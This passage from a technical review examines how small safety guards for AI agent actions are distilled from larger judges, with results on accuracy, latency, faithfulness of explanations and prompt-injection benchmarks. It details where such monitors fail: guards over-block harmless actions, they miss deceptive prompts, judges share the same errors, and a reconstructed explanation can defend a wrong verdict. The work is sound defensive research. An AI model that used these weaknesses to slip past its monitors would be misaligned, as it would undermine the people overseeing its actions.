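where $r_{i,j}$ is its reward, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future. Balance-GRPO, the version that Zheng and colleagues developed, multiplies the advantage by two weights:

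$$A'_{i,j} = c_i\,\omega_i\,A_{i,j}$$

The weight $c_i$ is larger for whichever class, safe or unsafe, has fewer examples in the batch. The weight $\omega_i$ is larger for the class that the student currently judges less accurately. It depends on $\bar\Delta$, which is the accuracy on safe examples minus the accuracy on unsafe ones, measured relative to a target gap:

$$\omega_i = \begin{cases} 1 + \lambda\max(-\bar\Delta,\,0) & \text{if example } i \text{ is safe}\\ 1 + \lambda\max(\bar\Delta,\,0) & \text{if example } i \text{ is unsafe} \end{cases}$$

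Zheng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 2, capped the weights and ignored gaps smaller than 2 percentage points. If the target gap is zero, the fine-tuned model's accuracies of 69.3% on safe examples and 91.1% on unsafe ones give safe examples a weight of about 1.4 and unsafe examples a weight of 1. The extra weight shrinks as the student's accuracy gap closes during training.

They compared this with standard GRPO and two simpler corrections. One raised the share of safe examples to 70%, and the other gave safe examples a fixed weight of 1.5 and unsafe ones 0.5.

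| Training | Overall accuracy | Safe examples correct | Unsafe examples correct | Gap (safe minus unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 79.7% | 69.3% | 91.1% | −21.8 |
| More safe examples | 81.4% | 84.5% | 76.2% | +8.3 |
| Standard GRPO | 81.5% | 75.3% | 88.3% | −13.0 |
| GRPO with fixed weights | 81.8% | 85.4% | 77.5% | +7.9 |
| Balance-GRPO | 82.2% | 78.4% | 86.4% | −8.0 |

Standard GRPO reduced the gap from 21.8 to 13.0 points, and Balance-GRPO reduced it to 8.0. Fixed weights gave a gap almost the same size as Balance-GRPO's but in the opposite direction, with the student missing unsafe examples more often than it wrongly flagged safe ones. A developer who compared only the size of the gap would rate the two methods equally, although fixed weights let through 22.5% of unsafe examples and Balance-GRPO let through 13.6%.

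Compared with standard GRPO, Balance-GRPO mostly trades one kind of error for the other. It gets 3.1 points more of the safe examples right and 1.9 points fewer of the unsafe ones. The trade looked better in a running agent with StepGuard checking every tool call. The agent completed 90.7% of harmless tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 85.3% under standard GRPO, and 66.7% on AgentDyn, compared with 60.0%. The share of successful attacks rose by 0.3 points on each benchmark. On 100 agent records that people had checked by hand, Balance-GRPO improved accuracy on both safe and unsafe cases, but only by four safe cases and three unsafe ones.

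Zheng and colleagues did not compare their method with the simpler option of changing how high the student's probability of "unsafe" must be before the screen blocks an action. If a student outputs only a verdict, a developer can adjust this threshold after training with little extra work. Adjusting it may work less well for StepGuard, which writes an analysis before its verdict and may therefore give almost every verdict a probability near 0 or 1.

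Balance-GRPO also has the limitation that Zhang and colleagues found in MobileGrail. If all eight answers to a harmless example are wrong in the same way, every advantage is zero, and multiplying by 1.4 changes nothing. A student that always blocks a particular kind of authorised command won't learn to allow it from reinforcement learning alone. The developer would have to return to fine-tuning on examples of that command, and could sensibly start with harmless uses of sensitive tools, the largest group among StepGuard's remaining false alarms.

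### Why short reasons may suit a small student

Research on mathematics suggests that the longest and most careful reasoning from the strongest available model is not the best training text for small students. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that small students tend to learn better from smaller teachers, while large students gain more from large ones. Small students also had trouble with long reasoning. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) summarises later work with similar results, including a finding that even a little long reasoning in the training data can sharply reduce a small student's performance.

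The 2025 study suggests that small models lack the background knowledge to follow a strong model's reasoning. As evidence, it compares two students with 1.5 billion parameters, one of them specialised for mathematics. The specialised student had much less trouble with long reasoning and gained more from a large teacher. If the same is true of action screens, a student that already knows what shell commands do would learn more from a detailed rationale than one that doesn't. A developer could start from a model trained on code, or first train the student to describe the effects of commands.

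The evidence from guards is less clear. At full precision, MobileGrail's students allowed 17.9% of violations when trained on short rationales and 19.0% when trained on long ones, a difference of about three cases in 290. The short-rationale student blocked something in 18.1% of the 210 harmless tasks and the long-rationale student in 14.3%, a difference of eight tasks. Longer rationales may help the student recognise permitted actions, but differences this small are weak evidence. Rounding the long-rationale student's weights to 4 bits, which should not improve its judgment, also reduced the number of harmless tasks in which it blocked something by eight. The one firm advantage of short rationales is therefore speed.

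The mathematical results also seem to conflict with the case for a capable judge, which makes fewer false blocks, but the two are compatible if the verdict and the reason come from separate steps. The strongest judge can decide whether to block, and then a smaller model, or the judge under strict instructions, can write one sentence naming the deciding fact. For the branch deletion, that could be "Deletes three shared branches that the user did not name." A reason written by another model may not be the one the judge relied on, so it needs the same check against the policy and the record as any other rationale.

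Developers can test the effect of rationale length on their own data by training two students on the same verdicts, one with short rationales and one with long, and comparing their errors on matched pairs of authorised and unauthorised actions. Fine-tuning StepGuard took about half an hour on four data-centre GPUs, and distilling MobileGrail took just over two hours on four workstation GPUs, so it is practical to repeat the experiment with several random seeds. The repeats would show whether a difference of eight tasks is larger than the variation between students trained the same way.

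## Whether the small model should reason before it answers

Anthropic's judge made far fewer false blocks once it wrote out its reasoning. A small model may benefit from reasoning too, but writing it out slows the model down. To keep the benefit without the delay, some developers train the small model on written reasons but have it output only a verdict. Others replace the written reasoning with a few steps of internal computation.

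Nearly all the evidence comes from guards that classify users' requests and chatbots' replies, so it is good for estimating how much time each design saves but less reliable for estimating how accurately each would classify agent actions.

### How much a written reason helps

GuardReasoner is a family of guard models that write a rationale before labelling whether a request is harmful, whether the reply refuses it and whether the reply is harmful. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these models with versions retrained to give the same labels directly. With 8 billion parameters, GuardReasoner wrote about 269 tokens of reasoning and took 792 ms per input, while the direct version took 68 ms. GuardReasoner's average F1 was 84.0, and the direct version's was 83.0. The two were almost equal at 1 billion parameters, and the direct version was slightly better at 3 billion. The direct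 versions started from GuardReasoner's weights, so they may have kept some benefit from its training on rationales.

Reasoning seems to help more when the guard has to find the relevant rule in a long policy. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this by deleting only the rule that each unsafe example broke, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B, a general model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases without written reasoning and 82% with it. DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained to apply custom policies without long reasoning, switched in only 36%. Written reasoning also made Qwen's verdicts more stable when the rules were reordered.

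Applying dozens of rules to an action is more like this task than like general moderation. Reasoning may therefore help an action screen more than it helped GuardReasoner, where the difference was one point.

### Reasoning in training, a bare verdict in use

*DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard with 4 billion parameters that outputs three short labels: the user's intent, the category of risk and the safety verdict. The researchers varied the share of training examples that included a written rationale. The model wrote no rationale in any of the tests, which covered only prompts and replies.

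| Training examples that included a rationale | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6 |
| All | 82.8 |
| Half, chosen at random | 84.0 |
| All borderline examples and half of the rest | 86.0 |

Training on rationales for every example made the model worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to produce labels after a chain of reasoning, when in use it had to produce them immediately. Concentrating the rationales on borderline examples worked better than using none, but only by 0.4 points, which could be chance.

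Two further stages of training raised the average from 86.0 to 87.8. The model answered each training example three times. When all three answers were wrong, Liu and colleagues trained it again on the correct answer with a full rationale. When only some were wrong, they used direct preference optimisation, which makes the right answer more likely relative to the wrong one. This second stage added 1.4 of the 1.8 points, so training on inconsistent cases helped more than choosing which examples had rationales. The same procedure would suit an action screen, where a student is likely to be inconsistent on vague requests. Liu and colleagues did not measure latency, but three short labels should take little longer than a plain verdict.

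#### A separate head for the verdict

The format mismatch disappears if the verdict never comes after the reasoning, even in training. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation*, achieve this with two outputs on one model. Each training sequence contains the input, a teacher's rationale and the correct label. A classification head reads the model's *hidden state* at the end of the input, meaning the vector of numbers that the model has computed at that point. The head can't use the rationale because each position in the model has access only to earlier text. The ordinary output layer, meanwhile, learns to write the rationale. The total loss is

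$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reason}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ measures errors in the head's verdict and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reason}}$ errors in predicting the text. Both losses adjust the same underlying layers, so learning to explain an answer can improve the hidden state that the head reads. In use, the model processes the input once and generates no tokens. It handled 96 to 142 times as many inputs per second as the same models did when they wrote out their reasoning.

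On seven general language tasks, average scores rose by 0.65% to 5.47% relative to an ordinary classifier. The largest gain was for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, whose average rose from 77.3 to 81.6, but more than half of that gain came from one task about cause and effect. When Xu and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter model rationales from other examples, its average fell from 87.5 to 82.5, below the 86.3 of a classifier trained without rationales. A developer should therefore check the judge's reasons even if the student will never write any. The tests did not cover safety or agent actions, and each setting had only one training run.

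SingGuard-NSFA, a guard model, also uses classification heads on a single forward pass, which suits a tight time limit. With a second head, the same pass could also identify which rule an action broke.

ADRAG uses a much smaller classifier, with 149 million parameters, and looks up similar examples to help it decide. A model this size needs about 0.3 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight. The lookup could let a developer correct an error by adding an example instead of retraining. For actions, however, it could return a nearly identical record with the opposite verdict, as in the branch examples. Matching the user's words separately from the command might reduce this risk.

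### How a model learns to reason without words

When a language model writes, it uses its hidden state to choose a token and then takes that token as its next input. In *latent reasoning*, the model skips the token and takes the hidden state itself as the next input:

$$\text{next input} = \begin{cases} e(w_t) & \text{when writing token } w_t\\ h_t & \text{when taking an internal step}\end{cases}$$

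Here $e(w_t)$ is the vector that represents the token and $h_t$ is the hidden state. A hidden state can hold more information than a single word, but a person can't read it.

An ordinary model has learned to process tokens rather than its own hidden states, and the training data contains no correct internal steps to copy. REALGUARD deals with this during training by removing the written reasoning one section at a time.

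1. The model starts as GuardReasoner, which writes three sections of reasoning (on the request, on whether the reply refuses it and on the reply's harmfulness) and then three labels.
2. For two passes through the data, one internal step replaces the section on the request. The model still has to produce the other two sections and the labels, and the loss counts only errors in that remaining text. Training adjusts the internal step so that it carries whatever helps to predict the rest.
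3. For the next two passes, a second internal step replaces the section on refusal.
4. For the last six passes, a third step replaces the remaining section, so only the labels are still in words.
5. In use, the model checks after each internal step how likely it is that the reasoning should end. It stops when this probability exceeds 70%, or after six steps, and then writes the labels.

For an action screen, the three sections could cover what the command does, what the user authorised and whether the policy allows the action. The judge would have to write its training rationales with the same three sections.

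Liu and colleagues compared the finished model with three alternatives, all trained from GuardReasoner's weights under matched settings. The table shows average F1.

| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner, unchanged | 81.67 | 82.52 | 83.95 |
| More training on written rationales | 82.04 | 82.78 | 83.61 |
| Labels only | 81.50 | 82.98 | 82.95 |
| Internal steps from the start, with no gradual replacement | 82.18 | 84.03 | 83.97 |
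| REALGUARD | 82.69 | 84.41 | 85.02 |

REALGUARD beat label-only training by 1.2 points at 1 billion parameters, 1.4 at 3 billion and 2.1 at 8 billion. It also beat continued rationale training at every size, so the extra training alone doesn't explain its advantage. The label-only models took 29, 50 and 68 ms, close to REALGUARD's 27, 49 and 57 ms. Dropping the written rationale saves time, and the internal steps improve accuracy with little effect on speed.

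Training without gradual replacement still produced roughly half or more of the gain over label-only training. In that version the model never saw a written rationale during the new training, so the extra computation may help by itself. Gradual replacement added 0.5, 0.4 and 1.1 points at the three sizes. Each row is a single run, and REALGUARD's average had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.2 points across three runs, so the benefit of gradual replacement is clear only at 8 billion parameters.

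The average also obscures a weakness against prompts written to deceive a guard. On these prompts, the 8-billion-parameter REALGUARD scored 92.6 and GuardReasoner scored 93.6. The gap was wider at 1 billion parameters, 89.2 to 92.0, but the two were level at 3 billion. The smallest model may have lost some of the protection that written reasoning provided, so a developer should test a latent student separately on attacks.

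### Other forms of internal reasoning

CoLaGuard uses a similar gradual replacement but always takes six internal steps. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, made each step more like a token by blending the hidden state with a weighted average of the vectors for the most likely next tokens. This raised F1 from 81.8 to 83.8, equal to GuardReasoner's score on the same tests of prompts and replies. The finished model scored 80.9 with no internal steps, but that comparison overstates the steps' value because the model was trained to use six.

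LPG receives the policy as part of its input, so a developer can change the rules without retraining. It takes four internal steps to analyse intent and six to find the relevant rules, then writes a short verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3". During training, its hidden state at the start of the verdict has to match the hidden state of a teacher model that has written out its reasoning. Without this requirement, accuracy on one benchmark fell by nearly 20 points. On another, with about 14 rules per example, Li and colleagues measured 68.1% accuracy with no internal steps, 72.2% with ten and 73.1% with written reasoning. The ten steps gave about four-fifths of the accuracy gain from written reasoning and took about a fifth of the time.

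The dual-hypothesis model, LR-GUARD, carries out all its reasoning steps in one pass. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) starts with a teacher that writes the most plausible innocent reading of a prompt, the most plausible harmful reading and a comparison of the two. For the branch deletion, the innocent reading could be that the user meant the remote branches, and the harmful one that the user meant only local ones. Every prompt to the student ends with 32 special tokens, eight for each reading and sixteen for the comparison. Because these tokens are part of the input, the student processes them all at once. Training aligns the student's hidden states at these tokens with those of the teacher, and the student scored above the teacher in six of nine tests on prompts.

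These studies used different hardware and test conditions, so the times are useful mainly for comparing the two entries within each row.

| Model | Internal steps | Time per input | Time for a model that writes its reasoning | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLaGuard, 8B | 6 | 342 ms | 4,408 ms | H100 |
| REALGUARD, 8B | 1.6 on average | 57 ms | 792 ms | Batches of 8 |
| LPG, 4B | 10 | 748 ms | 8,383 ms | A100, one input at a time |
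| LR-GUARD, 8B, verdict only | 32 in one pass | 70 ms | 9,360 ms | H100, one input at a time |
| LR-GUARD, 8B, with evidence | 32 in one pass | 505 ms | 9,821 ms | H100, one input at a time |

Batched timings understate how long a guard would take in an action screen, which usually checks one action at a time. With evidence included, LR-GUARD took 505 ms for a single input but 61 ms per input in batches of 50. REALGUARD would probably also take longer than 57 ms for a single action.

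A sequential internal step takes about as long as writing a token, because each needs its own pass through the model. CoLaGuard takes six internal steps and writes about nine more tokens than Llama Guard 3, and it is 231 ms slower. That is about 15 ms for each extra step or token, the same as GuardReasoner's average per token. Latent reasoning is fast only because it needs few steps. CoLaGuard spends more time writing its labels, about 13 tokens, than on its six reasoning steps. With a one-token verdict, it would probably take about 160 ms in total.

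### Learning when to reason

Most actions are plainly harmless, so a student could answer those at once and save its reasoning for the rest. AdaGuard learns when to reason, and its reward keeps the reasoning selective. A minimal reward with that effect would be

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{verdict correct}] - c\,\mathbf{1}[\text{model reasons}]$$

where $c$ is a small cost. Reasoning then pays only if it raises the chance of a correct verdict by more than $c$. With a cost of 0.1, the student should reason about an action if that raises its accuracy from 70% to 90%, but not if it raises it from 98% to 99%. If the cost is too high, the student never reasons, and if it is zero, the student has no reason to stop. For a safety screen, a missed dangerous action should also lose more reward than a false block, because the formula treats the two errors as equal.

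Reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO can teach the small model when to reason only if its sampled answers differ, so a developer may need to require some of them to include reasoning.

Selective reasoning shortens the average wait but not the longest one. With the times for the 8-billion-parameter models in the REALGUARD study, a student that reasoned about one action in ten would take about 140 ms on average, but 792 ms for each action it reasoned about. The saving over a long task is large, but a strict time limit on each check would still rule out written reasoning unless the slow cases went to another judge.

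REALGUARD's stopping rule is a milder version of the same idea, and it doesn't seem to track difficulty closely. When Liu and colleagues fixed the number of steps, they found that the 3-billion-parameter model needed only one step on a set of simple harmful requests, while a harder set benefited from four. When the stopping rule determined the number, the model averaged 4.1 steps on the simple set and 4.7 on the harder one. A model's decisions about when to stop therefore need to be tested against the number of steps each case requires.

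### What is lost without words

If the small model gives only a verdict, a reviewer can't see why it blocked an action, and the agent gets none of the feedback that helped MobileGrail's phone agent complete more tasks.

Even without full reasoning, a short output can give some of the evidence for a verdict. LPG's verdict gives the number of the broken rule in a few tokens. LR-GUARD lists the words that made a prompt unsafe, which takes about 435 ms. For an action, the evidence could be the part of the command that goes beyond the request.

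#### Reconstructing a reason afterwards

LR-GUARD can also write out reasoning in its teacher's style on request, using a second set of trained weights. It does this after giving its verdict, so the reasoning doesn't change the verdict. This adds about 2.3 seconds for a single input, but a screen would need it only for blocked actions. At the denial rate in OpenAI's snapshot, the average extra delay would be about 22 ms per reviewed action.

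Islam and colleagues compared the reconstructed text with the teacher's reasoning and found a semantic similarity of 0.83 to 0.89, on a scale where 1 means the same. The texts are close in topic and wording, but they could still differ on the fact that matters, such as whether the user named a branch. One annotator also checked 100 examples, half of them safe, and found that the reconstructed text kept all three parts of the teacher's reasoning in a majority of them and that its conclusion generally matched the student's verdict.

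A student model may copy the teacher's reasoning faithfully without basing its verdict on it. To test whether the internal tokens affect the verdict, Islam and colleagues replaced the tokens' hidden states with those from another prompt. States from a prompt with the same correct label raised the model's confidence in that label on average, and states from a prompt with the opposite label generally lowered it. This shows that the internal tokens influence the verdict, but it doesn't establish that the facts in the reconstructed text do. The part of the model that writes the explanation also has access to the prompt and could compose a plausible reason from that alone.

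REALGUARD's results suggest that this happens often. A separate small model writes explanations from the original text and the guard's internal steps. For the 8-billion-parameter guard, a language model rated 87.7% of these explanations acceptable, and people agreed with 94.8% of a sample of its ratings. When Liu and colleagues withheld the internal steps, 83.8% of explanations were still acceptable, compared with 59.0% when they withheld the text instead. The explanations' acceptability therefore comes mostly from rereading the text, not from the guard's own computation. In one example, the explanation fluently defended a wrong label.

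The student can use reasons it writes before the verdict when it decides, but they may still not be what caused the verdict. A developer can test any explanation by changing the fact it cites. If the student says it blocked the branch deletion because the user named no branches, adding the names to the request should change the verdict to "allow". If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

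### What carries over to agent actions

The time savings should carry over to screening actions, because they come from generating fewer tokens. But an agent's record can be much longer than a single prompt, and none of these designs reduces the time the model takes to read it. Reading time was already a limit on MobileGrail's phone.

Accuracy is much less certain, because text moderation models did poorly on tool calls when the user's request was harmless. A gain of one or two points on prompts doesn't show that a model can use internal steps to judge whether the user consented to a command.

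The closest test used recorded trajectories of agents operating websites, each paired with a policy. LPG scored an F1 of 77.9, almost the same as the 77.6 that GuardReasoner scored with written reasoning. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored far higher than both, at 87.8. The result suggests that internal reasoning can roughly match written reasoning on agent records, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of the internal steps. Li and colleagues also describe DRAFT, a guard that condenses its analysis of an agent's trajectory into internal vectors. DRAFT works with a fixed policy, as a student trained on one judge's rules would.

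In an action screen, written text can also carry information from one step to the next, as MobileGrail's notes on the user's authorisation do. Tests on single prompts don't measure this benefit. A student that reasons only in hidden states would keep no such record unless the software stored those states or the student wrote notes separately. Writing notes need not delay the verdict on the current action, because the student could decide first and update the notes while the action runs, as long as it finished updating them before the next check.

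## Testing the small model against the judge and in a running agent

A developer needs to test separately whether a trained student's verdicts match the judge's, whether those verdicts are correct, and whether an agent screened by the student does less harm and still finishes its work. A student can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Two models can make the same number of mistakes on different cases. When only two verdicts are possible, the student and the judge disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If the judge is wrong on a share $e_J$ of actions, the student on $e_S$, and both on $e_{JS}$, their agreement is

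$$A = 1 - e_J - e_S + 2e_{JS}$$

If the small model and the judge are each wrong on 10% of actions, their agreement can range from 80%, when their mistakes never overlap, to 100%, when they make the same mistakes.

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, drew this distinction in experiments with image classifiers. In one, the student had the same design as its teacher and could in principle have matched it perfectly, but the two agreed on fewer than 80% of test images. When the training set was small, the student was more accurate than its teacher, so it had not copied the teacher exactly. With a stronger teacher made of five networks, the best agreement was 86%. These images had 100 possible labels, so a student choosing between two verdicts should agree with its teacher more often.

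The main obstacle was training the student to match the teacher. In a smaller experiment, the student did not fully match the teacher even on the images it had trained on. Increasing the training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data raised agreement on those images only from 79% to 83%.

High agreement doesn't prove that copying worked, either. Stanton and colleagues found that students trained on a separate teacher often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own student did, because good models are often right and so give the same answers. In Weng and colleagues' study of reworded policies, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict on 87.5% of agent records, although neither is a copy of the other. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash agreed on only 63.3%. A developer therefore needs a baseline, such as how often the judge agrees with the same small model trained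 on another judge's verdicts. Only agreement above that baseline is evidence that the small model copied this particular judge.

In later work on language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) found that distillation raised the average accuracy of small models by up to 10%, but students that agreed more with their teachers were not more accurate. The correlation between agreement and accuracy was negative on all six mathematics tests, though clearly so on only two.

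*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (Agarwal, Khare and Kumar, 2026) examined which mistakes small particle-physics models inherit from their teachers. The models were trained to separate one kind of particle spray from background, a task with two possible answers. The study compared 30 combinations of teacher and student with the same students trained without a teacher. In all 30, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's false alarms, but distillation still removed more mistakes than it added, except in the cases where the teacher was least confident and wrong about half the time. In those cases, distillation pulled students towards the teacher's mistakes. For an action screen, the closest equivalent would be vague requests that are hard for the judge. The physics students also trained on the correct answers, which a student trained only on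 a judge's verdicts doesn't have.

### When 99.3% agreement is better than 99.5%

Suppose the judge blocks 50 of 10,000 actions. The table compares three possible students.

| Student | Judge's 50 blocks reproduced | Other actions blocked | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks nothing | 0 | 0 | 99.50% | 0 |
| Cautious | 40 | 60 | 99.30% | 0.53 |
| Permissive | 20 | 5 | 99.65% | 0.53 |

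As in the earlier example from OpenAI, the student that blocks nothing scores highly on agreement, and here it even beats the cautious one, which is far more useful. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two models would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each model kept its own block rate but chose its blocks at random. The judge allows 99.5% of actions and the cautious student allows 99%, so by chance both would allow 98.505% of actions and both would block 0.005%. Adding these gives a $p_e$ of 0.9851, and kappa is $(0.993 - 0.9851)/(1 - 0.9851)$, or about 0.53. For the student that blocks nothing, $p_e$ equals $p_o$, so kappa is 0.

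Real evaluations show the same effect. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a rule-based check and a language model judge agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 agent records, but kappa was only 0.09. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a judge matched a person's labels on 77 of 100 records, with a kappa of 0.14. The person had passed 90 of those records, so a judge that passed everything would have matched the person on 90.

Kappa weights both kinds of disagreement equally, so the permissive student gets the same score as the cautious one even though it misses 30 of the judge's blocks and the cautious one misses 10. Kappa also depends on how common blocks are, so developers can't compare kappas from test sets with different proportions of blocked actions. If the cautious student kept the same rates on a test set where the judge blocked half the actions, its kappa would rise from 0.53 to 0.79.

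The cautious student blocks 80% of the actions the judge blocks and 0.6% of the actions the judge allows. These two rates underlie the scores and are the most informative figures, though kappa is a useful summary.

### How the two models' errors combine

Agreement with the judge says how much the student loses in copying, but the judge also misses dangerous actions. Let $r_J$ be the share of dangerous actions that the judge catches, $a$ the share of those catches that the student reproduces, and $b$ the share of the judge's misses that the student catches. The student's own recall is then

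$$r_S = a\,r_J + b\,(1 - r_J)$$

If the judge catches 83% and the student reproduces 90% of those catches but catches nothing the judge misses, the student catches $0.9 \times 0.83$, or about 75%. The miss rate rises from 17% to 25%. To match the judge's recall, the student would also have to catch about half of the actions the judge misses, which is unlikely if it learned from the judge's verdicts on similar actions.

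The same formula gives a rough estimate for MobileGrail, the phone screen described earlier. Its judge recognised and blocked 95.5% of violations, and its final student 76.2%. The student therefore reproduced between 75% and 80% of the judge's catches, with the lower figure applying if it also caught every violation the judge missed.

False blocks combine differently because almost all actions are harmless. The cautious student's 60 extra blocks are 0.6% of the actions that the judge allows, which is more than the 0.4% false block rate that Anthropic reports for its judge. If such a student also copied all of that judge's false blocks, its false block rate would be about 1%.

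To measure $b$, the developer must know which dangerous actions the judge missed, so the labels must come from a source other than the judge. Other language models are a weak source because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. At that level, the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier judges, including those from different companies.

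Small decision models also share some of these mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language model judges on 84 cases that one such model had gotten wrong with high confidence. The judges repeated the error in 218 of their 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected if the errors were independent. A second judge may therefore confirm the student's verdict when both are wrong. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find shared mistakes. For an action screen, people have to label those examples.

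### SAGE: a distilled judge tested against people

*SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full comparison of a student, its judge and human experts. It describes a LinkedIn system that grades search results from 0 to 4 for how well they fit a query. The judge is GPT-o3 with a written policy. The student has 8 billion parameters and trained on 312,000 of the judge's outputs, with the less common grades boosted so that it would not learn to give everything a high grade.

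Le and colleagues aimed for a kappa of at least 0.7 between the student and human experts, rather than between the student and the judge. They used a weighted kappa, in which a disagreement between grades 3 and 4 counts a quarter as much as one between 0 and 4. A screen with three verdicts could use the same measure by ranking "ask" between "allow" and "block".

| Comparison | Job search | People search |
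|---|---|---|
| Two human experts | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Judge and human experts | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Student and human experts | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Student and judge | not given | 0.81 |

The student met the target in both kinds of search. In people search, it agreed more closely with the judge than with the experts, as expected if it had copied some of the judge's errors. The judge cost 92 times as much as the student per evaluation, close to the ratio of about 100 in PayPal's work on coding sessions.

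The judge's measured agreement with people may be somewhat overstated. During development, Le and colleagues reviewed cases where the judge disagreed with the experts' labels and corrected the labels that were wrong. With that correction alone, kappa rose from 0.67 to 0.71. The labels probably improved, but reviewing only disagreements misses cases where the judge and the experts made the same mistake.

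They then distilled the student again, into a pruned model with fewer than 0.6 billion parameters that outputs one token and can run while a user waits. Its kappa against the 8-billion-parameter student was 0.77. Each round of copying adds errors, so a developer needs to compare the final model's judgments with people's again.

SAGE shows that a much cheaper student can keep most of a judge's agreement with people, but errors matter less in grading search results than in screening actions. A poor search result does a user little harm, and errors partly cancel out when LinkedIn averages millions of grades to compare two search systems. An action screen has to catch each dangerous action, and such actions are rare. It also has to read a long record to work out what the user authorised, and attackers may have written part of that record.

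### StepGuard on single steps and finished trajectories

StepGuard's tests are closer to what an action screen does. Zheng and colleagues tested it on finished trajectories from three benchmarks and on single tool calls from TS-Bench, a collection that Mou and colleagues built. The tool calls came from the AgentDojo part of TS-Bench, which contains planted attacks, and the AgentHarm part, which contains harmful requests. The table shows accuracy.

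| Model | Finished trajectories | Single steps, AgentDojo | Single steps, AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 93.9% | 68.8% |
| StepGuard, 4B | 83.0% | 95.7% | 73.8% |
| TS-Guard, 7B | 71.5% | 91.7% | 76.2% |
| ShieldAgent-THU, 7B | 76.4% | 65.2% | 56.4% |
| AgentDoG, 4B | 74.1% | 53.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, the untrained base model | 70.5% | 86.6% | 72.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 46.5% | 73.0% | 82.2% |

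StepGuard classified about 20 more steps correctly than GPT-5.4 on each of the two sets of single steps. On AgentHarm, StepGuard did worse than TS-Guard, which Mou and colleagues trained, and Llama Guard 3, which handles openly harmful requests well. Repeated runs of StepGuard varied by less than 0.6 points, but they all used the same model trained by Zheng and colleagues, so they don't show how much retraining would change the result.

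#### Guards trained on finished trajectories

AgentDoG started from the same base model as the untrained Qwen3-4B in the table. Training on trajectories raised its accuracy on finished trajectories from 70.5% to 74.1%, but it did far worse than the base model on single steps. Its published accuracy and F1, combined with the mix of safe and unsafe steps in the AgentDojo set, imply that it flagged nearly all of the unsafe steps and about 65% of the safe ones. A likely reason is that a single step can make a whole trajectory count as unsafe. A guard that learns to recognise signs of trouble anywhere in the record may then flag every harmless step that comes after them.

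The same calculation gives a false block rate of about 6% for StepGuard and 8% for GPT-5.4 on the AgentDojo steps. Both caught at least 98% of the unsafe steps. At 6%, about 12 of every 200 harmless actions would be blocked, which is far too many for ordinary use. The rate should be lower in sessions without planted attacks, but only a test on ordinary logs can confirm that.

#### Accuracy on a benchmark is not agreement

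Zheng and colleagues compared each model's verdicts with the benchmarks' labels, so these scores don't measure how well StepGuard copies GPT-5.4. StepGuard also learned its verdicts from its own data generator, not from GPT-5.4. Both models average 83.0% on finished trajectories, but given their scores on the three benchmarks, their average agreement with each other could be anywhere from 66% to 96%. A developer who wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with StepGuard would still need to compare their verdicts case by case.

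#### Results in a running agent

Zheng and colleagues also placed several guards in front of the same agent, running on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On the first two benchmarks, they measured the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of harmless tasks the agent completed. On AgentHarm, they replaced the attack success rate with a score for harmful behaviour.

| Guard | Attacks, AgentDojo | Attacks, AgentDyn | Harm score, AgentHarm | Tasks, AgentDojo | Tasks, AgentDyn | Tasks, AgentHarm |
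|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 21.2% | 22.8 | 89.7% | 73.3% | 70.9% |
| StepGuard | 1.2% | 9.3% | 3.4 | 90.7% | 66.7% | 52.8% |
| TS-Guard | 6.2% | 13.8% | 5.4 | 92.8% | 70.0% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 12.3% | 15.7% | 14.0 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 67.3% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 18.1% | 20.0% | 1.3 | 85.3% | 70.0% | 18.7% |

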